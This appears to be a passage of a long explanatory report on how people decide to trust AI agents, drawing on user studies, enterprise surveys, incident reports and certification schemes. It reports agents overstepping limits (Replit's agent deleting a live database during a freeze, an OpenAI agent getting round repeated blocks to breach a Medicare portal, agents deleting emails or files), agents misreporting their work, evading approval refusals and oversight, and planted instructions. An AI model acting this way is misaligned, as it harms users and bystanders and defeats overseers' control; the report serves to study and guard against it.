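Usage records show what people do with agents, but not why they do it or what they would want before delegating more. Researchers can ask about both in interviews and surveys.

### First attempts with an agent

None of the 31 Americans in the study by Shome and colleagues had used an agent before, although 20 used chatbots or similar tools daily or almost daily. Most had a university degree, and only one was 65 or older. While thinking aloud, each attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

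Participants gave high average usability ratings, from 69 to 91 out of 100 depending on the task and the agent. Yet 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, and many did not notice when Operator failed. It often froze without an error message, and people blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent completed its task.

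The researchers identified five barriers and suggested ways to lower them.

| Barrier | What happened | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear abilities | People didn't know what to ask for, and some felt the first request had to be perfect | Agreeing a plan that lists the agent's steps and the user's |
| Trust taken for granted | Agents requested logins and suggested hotels without asking about preferences | Asking about preferences first, with options to choose from |
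| One way of working | Some people wanted to shape every slide and others only wanted the result, but the agents made little allowance for this | Letting people steer the plan and pause the work |
| Too much communication | Manus's log moved faster than people could read, and people struggled to put their preferences into words | Showing key progress first and details on request |
| Poor grasp of their own limits | Agents retried steps they could not complete, and one recommended courses that did not exist | Recognising a failure and asking for help |

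These remedies are untested, and shared planning may help less than hoped. In He and colleagues' experiment, editing reliably improved only one of three flawed agent plans.

Better models have probably reduced some of these problems since 2025, such as the invented courses, but agents still need to ask users about their preferences. Many participants wanted to choose flights themselves because their choice depended on air miles, stops and departure times in ways they found hard to explain. The traveller has the same problem with Friday's flight, and would do better to ask for three options than to try to write a perfect instruction.

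### Keeping the final decision

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, groups what matters to users under four headings: how they make requests, whether they can follow what the agent does, how much control they have, and what they expect of the agent. The researchers drew these from 11 existing agents and interviews with eight practitioners. They then checked the headings with 20 users, who booked holiday rentals or shopped online with an "agent" that a researcher was secretly operating.

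The researchers classified only three of the 612 comments under safety. Safety is still important, but people tend to comment on what they can see, such as the wrong rental, and they can't see an instruction hidden in a web page. A company that built only what users asked for could leave out protections they need.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers a wider range of tasks. The 289 participants were US adults with some experience of AI, and each judged nine of 45 imagined uses of an agent, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or work tasks. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. In written comments, people often wanted the agent to do much of the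 work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

However, broad categories like "communication" can mislead. Someone may welcome an agent's help with correspondence but still want it to ask before sending certain emails. Students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues, for example, wanted the agent to ask before sending an email to a professor.

Privacy concerns did not independently predict how much automation people wanted, but respondents didn't have to hand over any data in this survey. The other links are correlations between answers each person gave at the same time. People who like AI may report both more trust and more interest in automation, so the survey can't show that raising trust would make them delegate more.

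The largest study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers AI in general. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People could raise several concerns, and Claude sorted their answers into categories. "Unreliability" included the complaint that checking AI's work can take so much effort that it defeats the purpose of using it. The effort of checking is k in the earlier decision rule.

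The study was open only to people with Claude accounts, so it missed many of those who had given up on AI because it was unreliable. It also doesn't show how common the concern is among people who delegate to agents. Still, 81% of those interviewed said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it, so people can benefit from a system while worrying about its mistakes.

### Persuading people to trust an agent

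A blueprint for increasing the use of agents, published by the business school Wharton (April 2026), starts from the premise that agents already work and that the main barriers are now psychological. Its advice mixes ways of helping people judge an agent with ways of making any agent seem more trustworthy. Advice is probably of the second kind if it would work equally well for an agent that gets one booking in five wrong.

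| Advice in the blueprint | Would it work for a bad agent? | What would help a user judge |
|---|---|---|
| Create a sense of ownership, for example by naming the agent | Yes | Its error rate on similar tasks |
| Give precise figures even where round ones seem easier | Yes, since a wrong fare of $214.37 looks as exact as a right one | A link to the airline's own price |
| Point to full inboxes and approaching deadlines | Yes, and people in a hurry may check less | The time that users save after checking the work |
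| Show successful outcomes | Often, since most bad agents succeed sometimes | Successes and failures out of a stated number of tasks |
| State the agent's limits and where it fails | Less easily, if the statement is honest | Test results that support the statement |

Encouragement can help a traveller who refuses to delegate Friday's flight out of vague unease, because refusing gives up about $17 (the $25 saving minus the $8.30 expected cost of errors). But the same encouragement could persuade them to delegate the $5,000 trip with too weak a check. Giving the agent a name doesn't make it better at either task, so any trust the name creates is not calibrated.

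Wharton also recommends requiring approvals, keeping people attentive when the stakes are high, and showing them how to pause, stop or reverse the agent's actions. Concerns about control, such as being unable to audit what an agent did, accounted for 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI. A company can address the auditing concern by providing a usable log, which would help even users who never come to trust the agent.

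### How organisations limit the agents they use

Many organisations that already run agents allow them little autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 agents that were in live use or pilots.

Among the 60 respondents who said how long their agent works alone, 68% said it takes no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, and 74% of them used human checking. The paper describes these teams as depending primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used a model as a judge. Both samples are small. Even with random sampling, the true share could plausibly be about 56% to 79% for the first figure and about 57% to 86% for the 74% who used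 human checking.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agent to a fixed sequence of work. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Teams also described releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and experts are close by.

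Some teams had a model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. The shop could do the same with the agent's refund decisions. The random sample would give staff a chance to find mistakes in high-confidence decisions, which they would miss if they reviewed only the low-confidence ones.

Teams may rely on human review because it is the best check they have, so their reliance does not always mean that it works well. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and some said such sets took months to build. The insurance team may learn of an error only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

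Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users or pilot testing, so their study leaves out most of the failures. Abandoned projects may have had the same short runs and human checks, so the study can't show that these limits made the agents it covered succeed. The figures also predate the rapid growth in longer tasks during 2026.

### What software practitioners allow

*Let the Agent Do It?* examines individual decisions in more detail. In 2026, the researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. These practitioners can read commands that would confuse most users, but the limits they set for agents are easy to understand.

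| Response | Type of request or condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98% |
| | Work in an isolated environment | 82% |
| | Access with clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69% |
| | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
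| | Full administrator control | 56% |

An agent's permissions may allow actions that the task doesn't call for. One interviewee gave an agent edit access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Pochampally and colleagues similarly distinguish trust in an agent's ability from trust that it will respect what the user authorised.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action, such as opening a password file, or every approach that needs the password.

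Repeated approval is ambiguous for a similar reason. About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another often approved them in a rush to finish.

Users may therefore approve an action because they checked it, because similar actions have gone well before, or because they wanted to dismiss the message. Relying on past results can be sensible, and 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. But a record of clicks doesn't show why someone approved an action, so software that learns from past choices, like Wu and colleagues' model, could treat approvals given out of fatigue as preferences and then approve such actions automatically.

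The researchers relied on self-reports, so they couldn't measure how much fatigue changed decisions. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence on that point, because testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. A permission system could allow for fatigue by suggesting a new rule when the user isn't busy, with examples of what the rule would permit, instead of inferring one from forty quick approvals.

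### What business surveys can show

Surveys of executives cover more organisations in less detail. Companies that sell related products paid for some of these surveys, and the questions vary so much that the percentages indicate only general tendencies.

Organisations' willingness to let agents change live software without human review has fallen sharply, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published by the technology news site VentureBeat. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers agents that exceeded their limits, and *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers firms that let agents retrieve information but not act on it. Two further surveys on human approval appear in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Enterprises aren't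 quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026).

| Report | Who ran the survey, and whom they asked | Question, as reported | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb | VentureBeat; 140 readers and panel members | Do you allow certain live changes on automated test results alone, or plan to within a year? | 56% of those with autonomous agents, against 75% a month earlier |
| Mascellino | EMA for Cequence Security; 202 technology and security leaders | Have agents acted outside their intended scope? | 65% yes, including 29% with a measurable impact |
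| PYMNTS | PYMNTS; 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | What access do agents get? | Look-up only at 100% of wholesalers, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms |
| Pogorelec | Vanson Bourne; 3,600 decision-makers at firms with revenue above $500 million | Can your team's AI act without routine review or human approval? | 54% to 59% yes, depending on the type of AI |
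| Kobie | Riverbed; IT managers and technology leaders | Would your organisation let AI make operational decisions without human approval? | 77% no |

VentureBeat's July and August samples consisted of different volunteers, so they are not comparable enough to show that opinion changed across the whole market in a month. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but that can't explain why the share willing to do without human review fell. These buyers were more willing than average in both months, so having more of them should have raised the share. Among these buyers alone, it fell from 88% to 61%. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as industry or company size.

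The 56% also includes the 24% of organisations with autonomous agents that were still building towards allowing such changes. Only 32% already allowed them, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The combined share falls to 47% when organisations without autonomous agents are included. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), from July, reports a figure of two-thirds across 157 enterprises. The two percentages may not cover the same kind of group, so comparing them could exaggerate or hide a change.

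EMA's 65% is a share of organisations, so a company with dozens of agents counts once, whether one agent overreached once or all of them do so daily. The coverage doesn't define "scope", so the incidents could range from opening an extra file to deleting a database. Cequence has an interest in an alarming result, but the figure could also be too low because 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents.

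Judging by its percentages, PYMNTS surveyed about 20 firms in each industry. All 20 wholesalers limited agents to look-up access, but even if the sample were random, up to about 14% of all such wholesalers could be giving agents more. The same bound applies to the error rate of an agent that has handled 20 cases without an error.

PYMNTS asked about agents, while Vanson Bourne asked about several kinds of AI, including older software that automates fixed processes, and counted systems that act within set rules. Their different findings on how freely AI acts therefore need not conflict. Organisations can also want both automation and control. In Riverbed's survey, 90% of respondents wanted agents to power IT operations within two years, which is compatible with human approval if agents prepare decisions and people make them.

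### The evidence organisations ask for

Five kinds of evidence recur across these interviews and surveys. The shop could make a request based on each one before letting an agent handle refunds.

| Evidence | Who wants it or lacks it | What the shop could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot results | Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues started with employees. In the survey covered by Plumb, 61% of organisations that test agents before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass and then fail customers | Results on the shop's own refund requests, including failures found after launch |
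| Logs | 58% of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted lasting records. According to Mascellino, 46% of organisations could not easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days | A record of every payment, refusal and message, with the reason |
| Access limits | 56% of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted finer controls, and most firms in the survey by PYMNTS allowed only look-up access | A cap on refunds and no access to stored card details |
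| A way to undo | Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* considered whether they could reverse an action, and one relied on backups | A tested way to cancel a pending refund and reopen a refused claim |
| Someone accountable | Pogorelec reports that 37% of decision-makers said AI had confused who owns a decision | A named employee who can stop the agent and overturn its decisions |

The evidence that users need logs and access limits is the most direct, because practitioners chose them when asked what they wanted. The evidence that they need a way to undo an agent's actions comes mainly from interviews. The survey on accountability shows that organisations have a problem, but it doesn't show that they agree on a solution.

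Buyers' stated priorities depend on how a survey groups the options. In Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a survey of more than 1,500 businesses by a company that sells automation software, 47% ranked "security, auditability, traceability and guardrails" as a top consideration. Because that answer combines four items, it doesn't show whether buyers care about logs or about keeping attackers out. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of the people building agents put technical performance first, while 3% chose governance. If builders and buyers do have different priorities, a capable agent may not come with good records.

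None of these surveys asked the people affected by an agent's decisions. A customer whose claim for a cracked kettle is refused might want to know that an agent made the decision, why it refused and how to reach a person. The agent's supplier is unlikely to offer this unless the shop asks for it.

### Why people's answers differ from what they do

People are often more confident in their controls than their practices justify. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set up agents with the minimum access required. Among the software practitioners, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully.

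One reason people may be more cautious in surveys than at work is that favouring caution in a survey takes no effort, whereas a real request interrupts their work. A practitioner with three hours to deliver a piece of software described testing the generated code and sending it out without reading any of it. The same person might sincerely tell a researcher that important code needs review.

Executives may also be describing rules that their staff don't follow. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

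People can't report mistakes they didn't notice. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants did not realise Operator had failed until the researcher stepped in. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The survey and interviews used different people and formats, but a conversation may also expose gaps in understanding that a tick-box question misses.

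VentureBeat's July article reports that only one enterprise in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, even though two-thirds allowed or were working towards changes that depended on it. An organisation can reasonably doubt its tests and still use them to approve a change that it can reverse in a minute, because an error would do little harm.

People's answers are most useful for setting limits in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. If the shop's staff agree that the agent should never see card details, the shop should block its access to them rather than have it ask for permission. In Yan's experiment, when people's own rules required the agent to ask, they approved most of the requests that overreached. An employee with forty refunds waiting may well do the same.

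## What incident reports show

Surveys like EMA's count the organisations whose agents have exceeded their limits, while an incident report describes a single failure, often in enough detail to show what the user asked for, what the agent did and why nothing stopped it. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 are unusually well documented because the people affected described them in public or a government released its correspondence.

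### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, and according to SaaStr the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

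Two safeguards were missing. The development version and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not expected. Replit also had no setting that could enforce a freeze, so the freeze was only a written instruction to the agent.

The agent then wrongly reported that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it had little basis for any answer. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this generated text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

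Replit responded by separating the two databases and improving its restore function. According to Replit's current documentation, continuing to develop a published app doesn't directly change its live data. The company also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

### A purchase without a confirmation

Soon after OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to grocery services that had a credit card on file. In his column, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Fowler writes that he walked away from the computer and then got an alert from the card company. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, although it had found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. The AI Incident Database's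 *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip, while Operator reported $19.68.

Operator should have asked before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had failed to. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published at launch, helps explain the failure. The model itself had to recognise when to ask, and in tests on 607 tasks it asked an average of 92% of the times it should have. At that rate, a user who made 20 purchases would have about an 81% chance of at least one going through without being asked (1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81).

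### An inbox that was larger than the test

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so she knew more than most users about how agents go wrong. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. It deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

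The real inbox was much larger, and its size appears to have caused the failure. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part, a process called compaction. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, and Dataconomy reports that compaction removed Yue's safety instruction. Weeks of good results on a small inbox did not show how the agent would behave afterwards.

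The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public register that includes *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Its summary, which the register labels as AI-generated, instead attributes the deletion to an agent that ignored commands. The difference affects the remedy, because a more obedient model might follow an instruction that an earlier one ignored, but no model can follow an instruction that its software has removed. Yue's later attempts to stop the agent were a separate failure, since the only stop control that worked was at the computer itself.

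### A breach nobody noticed for weeks

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of the Australian government, which had delegated nothing to it. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks.

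Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A flaw in the portal let it run instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

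OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or deleted anything. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the deputy prime minister calls the information "not particularly sensitive". The notification was slow, though:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
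|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the flaw existed |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach |

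The email came twelve weeks after the breach and about four weeks after OpenAI had documented what happened. Throughout those twelve weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

Agents can also harm bystanders while running ordinary errands. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026) drew attention to an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the other customer had no chance to refuse.

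### Instructions and enforced limits

In each of the four main cases, people relied on the agent to behave as they wished when it was technically able to do otherwise. Yan concludes from the incident with Yue's inbox that a system does not necessarily enforce instructions given in ordinary language.

| Case | What people relied on | A limit that software could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A written freeze | No access to the live database |
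| Operator | The model recognising when to ask | A payment step that only the user can complete |
| OpenClaw | "Don't action until I tell you to" | Permission to read email but not delete it |
| OpenAI's research agent | The agent accepting a refusal | Access only to approved websites |

A user can check whether a rule is enforced by asking what would happen if the agent ignored it. If a payment that breaks the rule would still go through, the rule is only an instruction. When Operator's model failed to ask for confirmation, nothing blocked the action, although the confirmations had looked like a barrier. Per-action approval protects the user only if separate software holds the action until the user answers.

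Enforced limits can also fail. The Medicare portal was supposed to keep outsiders away from its internal files, but a flaw in the server made them accessible. Limits on an agent's tools often have gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a common pattern in which the software blocks the agent's built-in delete function, but the agent can still delete the same file by running a general command. Forbidding that command may not help, because many others have the same effect.

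Users may remove a limit that gets in the way of legitimate work. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A dependable limit therefore controls what the agent's account can do, whatever command the agent uses. The shop could set its $200 refund cap with its payment provider as well as in the agent's policy. The traveller could give the assistant a card with a $300 limit. Both limits would hold even if the agent lost or ignored its instructions, though neither would make it choose a better flight or judge a cracked kettle correctly.

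### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looks for common causes across 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

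Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels. Each report could be labelled with more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
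| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 | It skipped the user's rules while solving a problem |
| The model followed planted instructions | 21 | It leaked secrets after reading a web page |
| A technical safeguard failed | 147 | It used a general command to get round a blocked function |
| Fixed permissions did not suit the task | 130 | It could overwrite files holding passwords |
| The user's review did not prevent the problem | 105 | The user approved a script without seeing its effects |

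Among the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the model ignored an instruction in 38 and lost one through compaction in 28, so Yue's case was not isolated. At least 10 reports involved both problems.

The 105 reports in which user review failed include 80 with auto-approve on and 31 with uninformative approval requests. Clearer requests might have helped in those 31, but they don't help users who have turned requests off. A backup or an enforced limit protects those users better.

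The researchers also examined the consequences of the 207 reported cases of harm or demonstrated attacks. In cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss, 31% were easy to put right and 29% took substantial effort. In cases where they knew how the agent responded, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. After a suspected failure, a user should therefore check the files directly and, as Lemkin did, try to restore a backup even if the agent reports that none exists.

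### Why incidents cannot show how often agents fail

One confirmed incident shows that a failure is possible and that the damage can be at least that bad. It can also show which check failed. In the earlier decision rule, this helps with estimating L, the loss from a missed error, and d, the chance of catching one. It hardly helps with s, the agent's success rate, because calculating a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The incident with Fowler's eggs is a good reason for the traveller to limit the card, but it can't show whether an agent buys without asking once in ten purchases or once in ten thousand.

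Without usage figures, comparisons between products are unreliable. The 290 reports include 97 about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, another coding agent. If people had used Claude Code for ten million sessions and Cursor for one million, Claude Code would have about 10 reports per million sessions and Cursor 37. If the usage figures were reversed, Claude Code would have 97 and Cursor about 4.

The same problem affects the finding that auto-approve contributed to about 28% of the reports. In Anthropic's records, users had full auto-approve on in about 20% to just over 40% of Claude Code sessions, depending on their experience. If the proportions were similar across all the products in the study, auto-approve would appear in the reports about as often as it appears in ordinary use. There are good reasons to think that removing a check adds risk, but the 28% figure doesn't measure how much.

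Reports are also a skewed sample of failures, because someone has to notice the problem, connect it to the agent and take the trouble to write about it. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers knew when they noticed it. That figure is probably too high for failures in general, because unnoticed harm is seldom reported. Many of the reports also come from GitHub, so the sample includes many cases involving programmers' files and few involving travellers' bookings.

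Tests can provide error rates, which incident reports lack. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran it on 100 tasks like those it expected users to request and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. These results describe an early model on tasks that OpenAI chose, but someone deciding whether to delegate can use the error rate to help estimate the risk.

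### What companies disclose

Until recently, outsiders learned about most agent failures from users and reporters. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing its own cases under a new framework that covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and unapproved coordination between AI systems (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest cases as critical, but it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

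The list is useful because it includes failures that no customer could have seen. The first six, for example, all happened during training or evaluation, so they are weak evidence about the finished products people use.

OpenAI also chooses what to publish. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of the company's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Without a standard, a company that publishes 19 cases may appear worse than a competitor that doesn't look for any.

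According to the Medicare documents, OpenAI found that breach in a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a rare indication of how many runs were examined. The published cases are not a count of every bad run, and nobody outside the company knows how many the review missed. Many of those runs may also have given the agent no opportunity to do anything comparable. Dividing the 19 published cases by a billion gives less than one in 50 million runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often such failures happen.

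Independent catalogues include incidents by different criteria, so their totals can't be combined into one larger sample. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. It would exclude many of the honest mistakes among the 290 file reports.

### Turning reports into a track record

Better descriptions of individual failures would be a first step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what records developers and deployers should keep for investigators. It emphasises the tools an agent used and its reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Investigators could use such records to determine whether Yue's agent ignored an instruction or no longer had it, and to help decide who should pay for the damage.

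To estimate a failure rate, outsiders would need several further facts:

- **Use:** how many tasks of each type the agent handled.
- **Version and settings:** which model and software were running, what the agent could access, and whether a person approved its actions.
- **Definition:** what counts as a failure, fixed before anyone counts.
- **Detection:** how many tasks somebody checked, and how they chose them.
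- **Outcome:** what the failure cost, whom it affected, how much they recovered, and how long it took to discover and report.

A supplier that publishes only complaints and total use can give a badly misleading failure rate, because many failures may go undetected. Suppose a supplier's agent handles 200,000 refund requests in three months and shops report 12 wrong payments, a failure rate of 0.006%. An independent reviewer then checks 1,000 of those requests at random and finds eight wrong payments. The estimated rate becomes 0.8%, or about 1,600 wrong payments in total, with a 95% interval from roughly 700 to 3,100. Even at the low end, the shops would have reported fewer than one in fifty of them.

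Reports of near misses would help too. If an agent tries to issue a $5,000 refund and an enforced limit blocks it, nobody loses anything, but the attempt shows what the agent might do without that limit. A supplier that records only completed harm would have no record of the attempt.

The shop can produce much of this itself. Its software already logs every refund request, so the shop knows the total number of requests. Staff can check a random sample of them each month, including refusals, as well as the cases customers complain about.

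## Outside assurance: audits, standards, insurance and liability

The shop can test its agent on its own refunds but cannot examine the model behind it, and the traveller can test very little. Both can rely on checks that others have made, or look for someone else to pay for the agent's mistakes.

| Form of assurance | Who checks, and against what | Who pays for it | Does it answer "will it do my task?" |
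|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety information | Usually the developer, against its own criteria | The developer | Only if it includes results on similar tasks |
| Certificate for a company's procedures | An outside auditor, against a management standard | The company seeking the certificate | No |
| Certificate for an agent | Outside auditors and testers, against a standard for agents | The agent's seller | In part, if the tests resemble the task |
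| Evaluation of a developer | Specialists, against the developer's claims about severe risks | Depends on the arrangement | No |
| Liability | A court or tribunal, against the law, after a loss | Whoever brings or defends the claim | No, but it may return some of the loss |
| Insurance | An insurer, against its own forecast of claims | The policyholder | Only if the price depends on how the agent does that task |

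### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Eight of their questions about each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%). Information was missing most often for the platforms that businesses use to build their own agents (66% of entries) and least often for chat assistants (44%).

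Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers could document outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. The others had at most a report about the underlying model, which leaves out the tools, memory and instructions that a product adds.

An empty entry in the Index could mean that a developer tested its agent and kept the results private, or that it never ran a test. The University of Cambridge's summary, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as withholding evidence of their safety practices, but the Index can't establish that. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

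A full set of entries doesn't show that an agent is safe either, since the researchers recorded what companies had published and did not test the agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. Anthropic has reported, for example, that Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 17% of real overreaching actions. That figure is unflattering, but it is more useful to a buyer than an empty entry.

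Vague disclosure is common too. HubSpot, which sells business software, has had outsiders try to break into its Breeze agents. But Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or the results, so a buyer can't tell how well the agents resisted the attacks.

The entries about control are probably the most useful to the traveller. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they work autonomously. According to the Index, Perplexity's Comet proceeds without approval steps once started. Comet did pause before paying for the Travel Weekly reporter's flight, but the reporter had asked it to, so it may have been following only that instruction and not an enforced limit.

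The Index leaves out agents built for a single job, so the shop may not find its refund agent there. It can still ask its supplier the same questions: what protections are built in, who has tested this product rather than the model, what they found, and what has gone wrong so far.

### Certificates for procedures and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. The certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any one agent. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for refunds, so a certified company could still sell an agent that gets one in five wrong.

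The certificate still has some value, because a supplier with a working procedure for changes is more likely to warn the shop before replacing the model. But the certificate is evidence about the supplier, so the shop should look elsewhere for evidence about the agent.

AIUC-1, a standard for agents from a small company called AIUC, is meant to fill that gap. The entry *AIUC-1* on arc42's software quality site cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Certification combines an audit of procedures with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. BSI, a British standards and certification body, audits the seller's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. So part of an AIUC-1 certificate also concerns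 procedures, and in some of the areas that call for judgement, a seller can meet a requirement with documents alone.

In Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman describe thousands of simulated attacks, each of which an agent either passes or fails. This is their account of their own product. If it is accurate, the tests provide evidence of how well an agent resists attacks, which the shop can't easily test itself. If an agent resisted 3,000 independent attacks without a failure, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate against similar attacks below about 0.1%. But an agent can resist every planted instruction and still misread the policy on cracked kettles. The shop would also need to know what counts as passing, and whether the testers gave the agent the same tools and permissions that the shop will.

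The certificate is based on an annual audit, but testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, so the buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results after the model changes.

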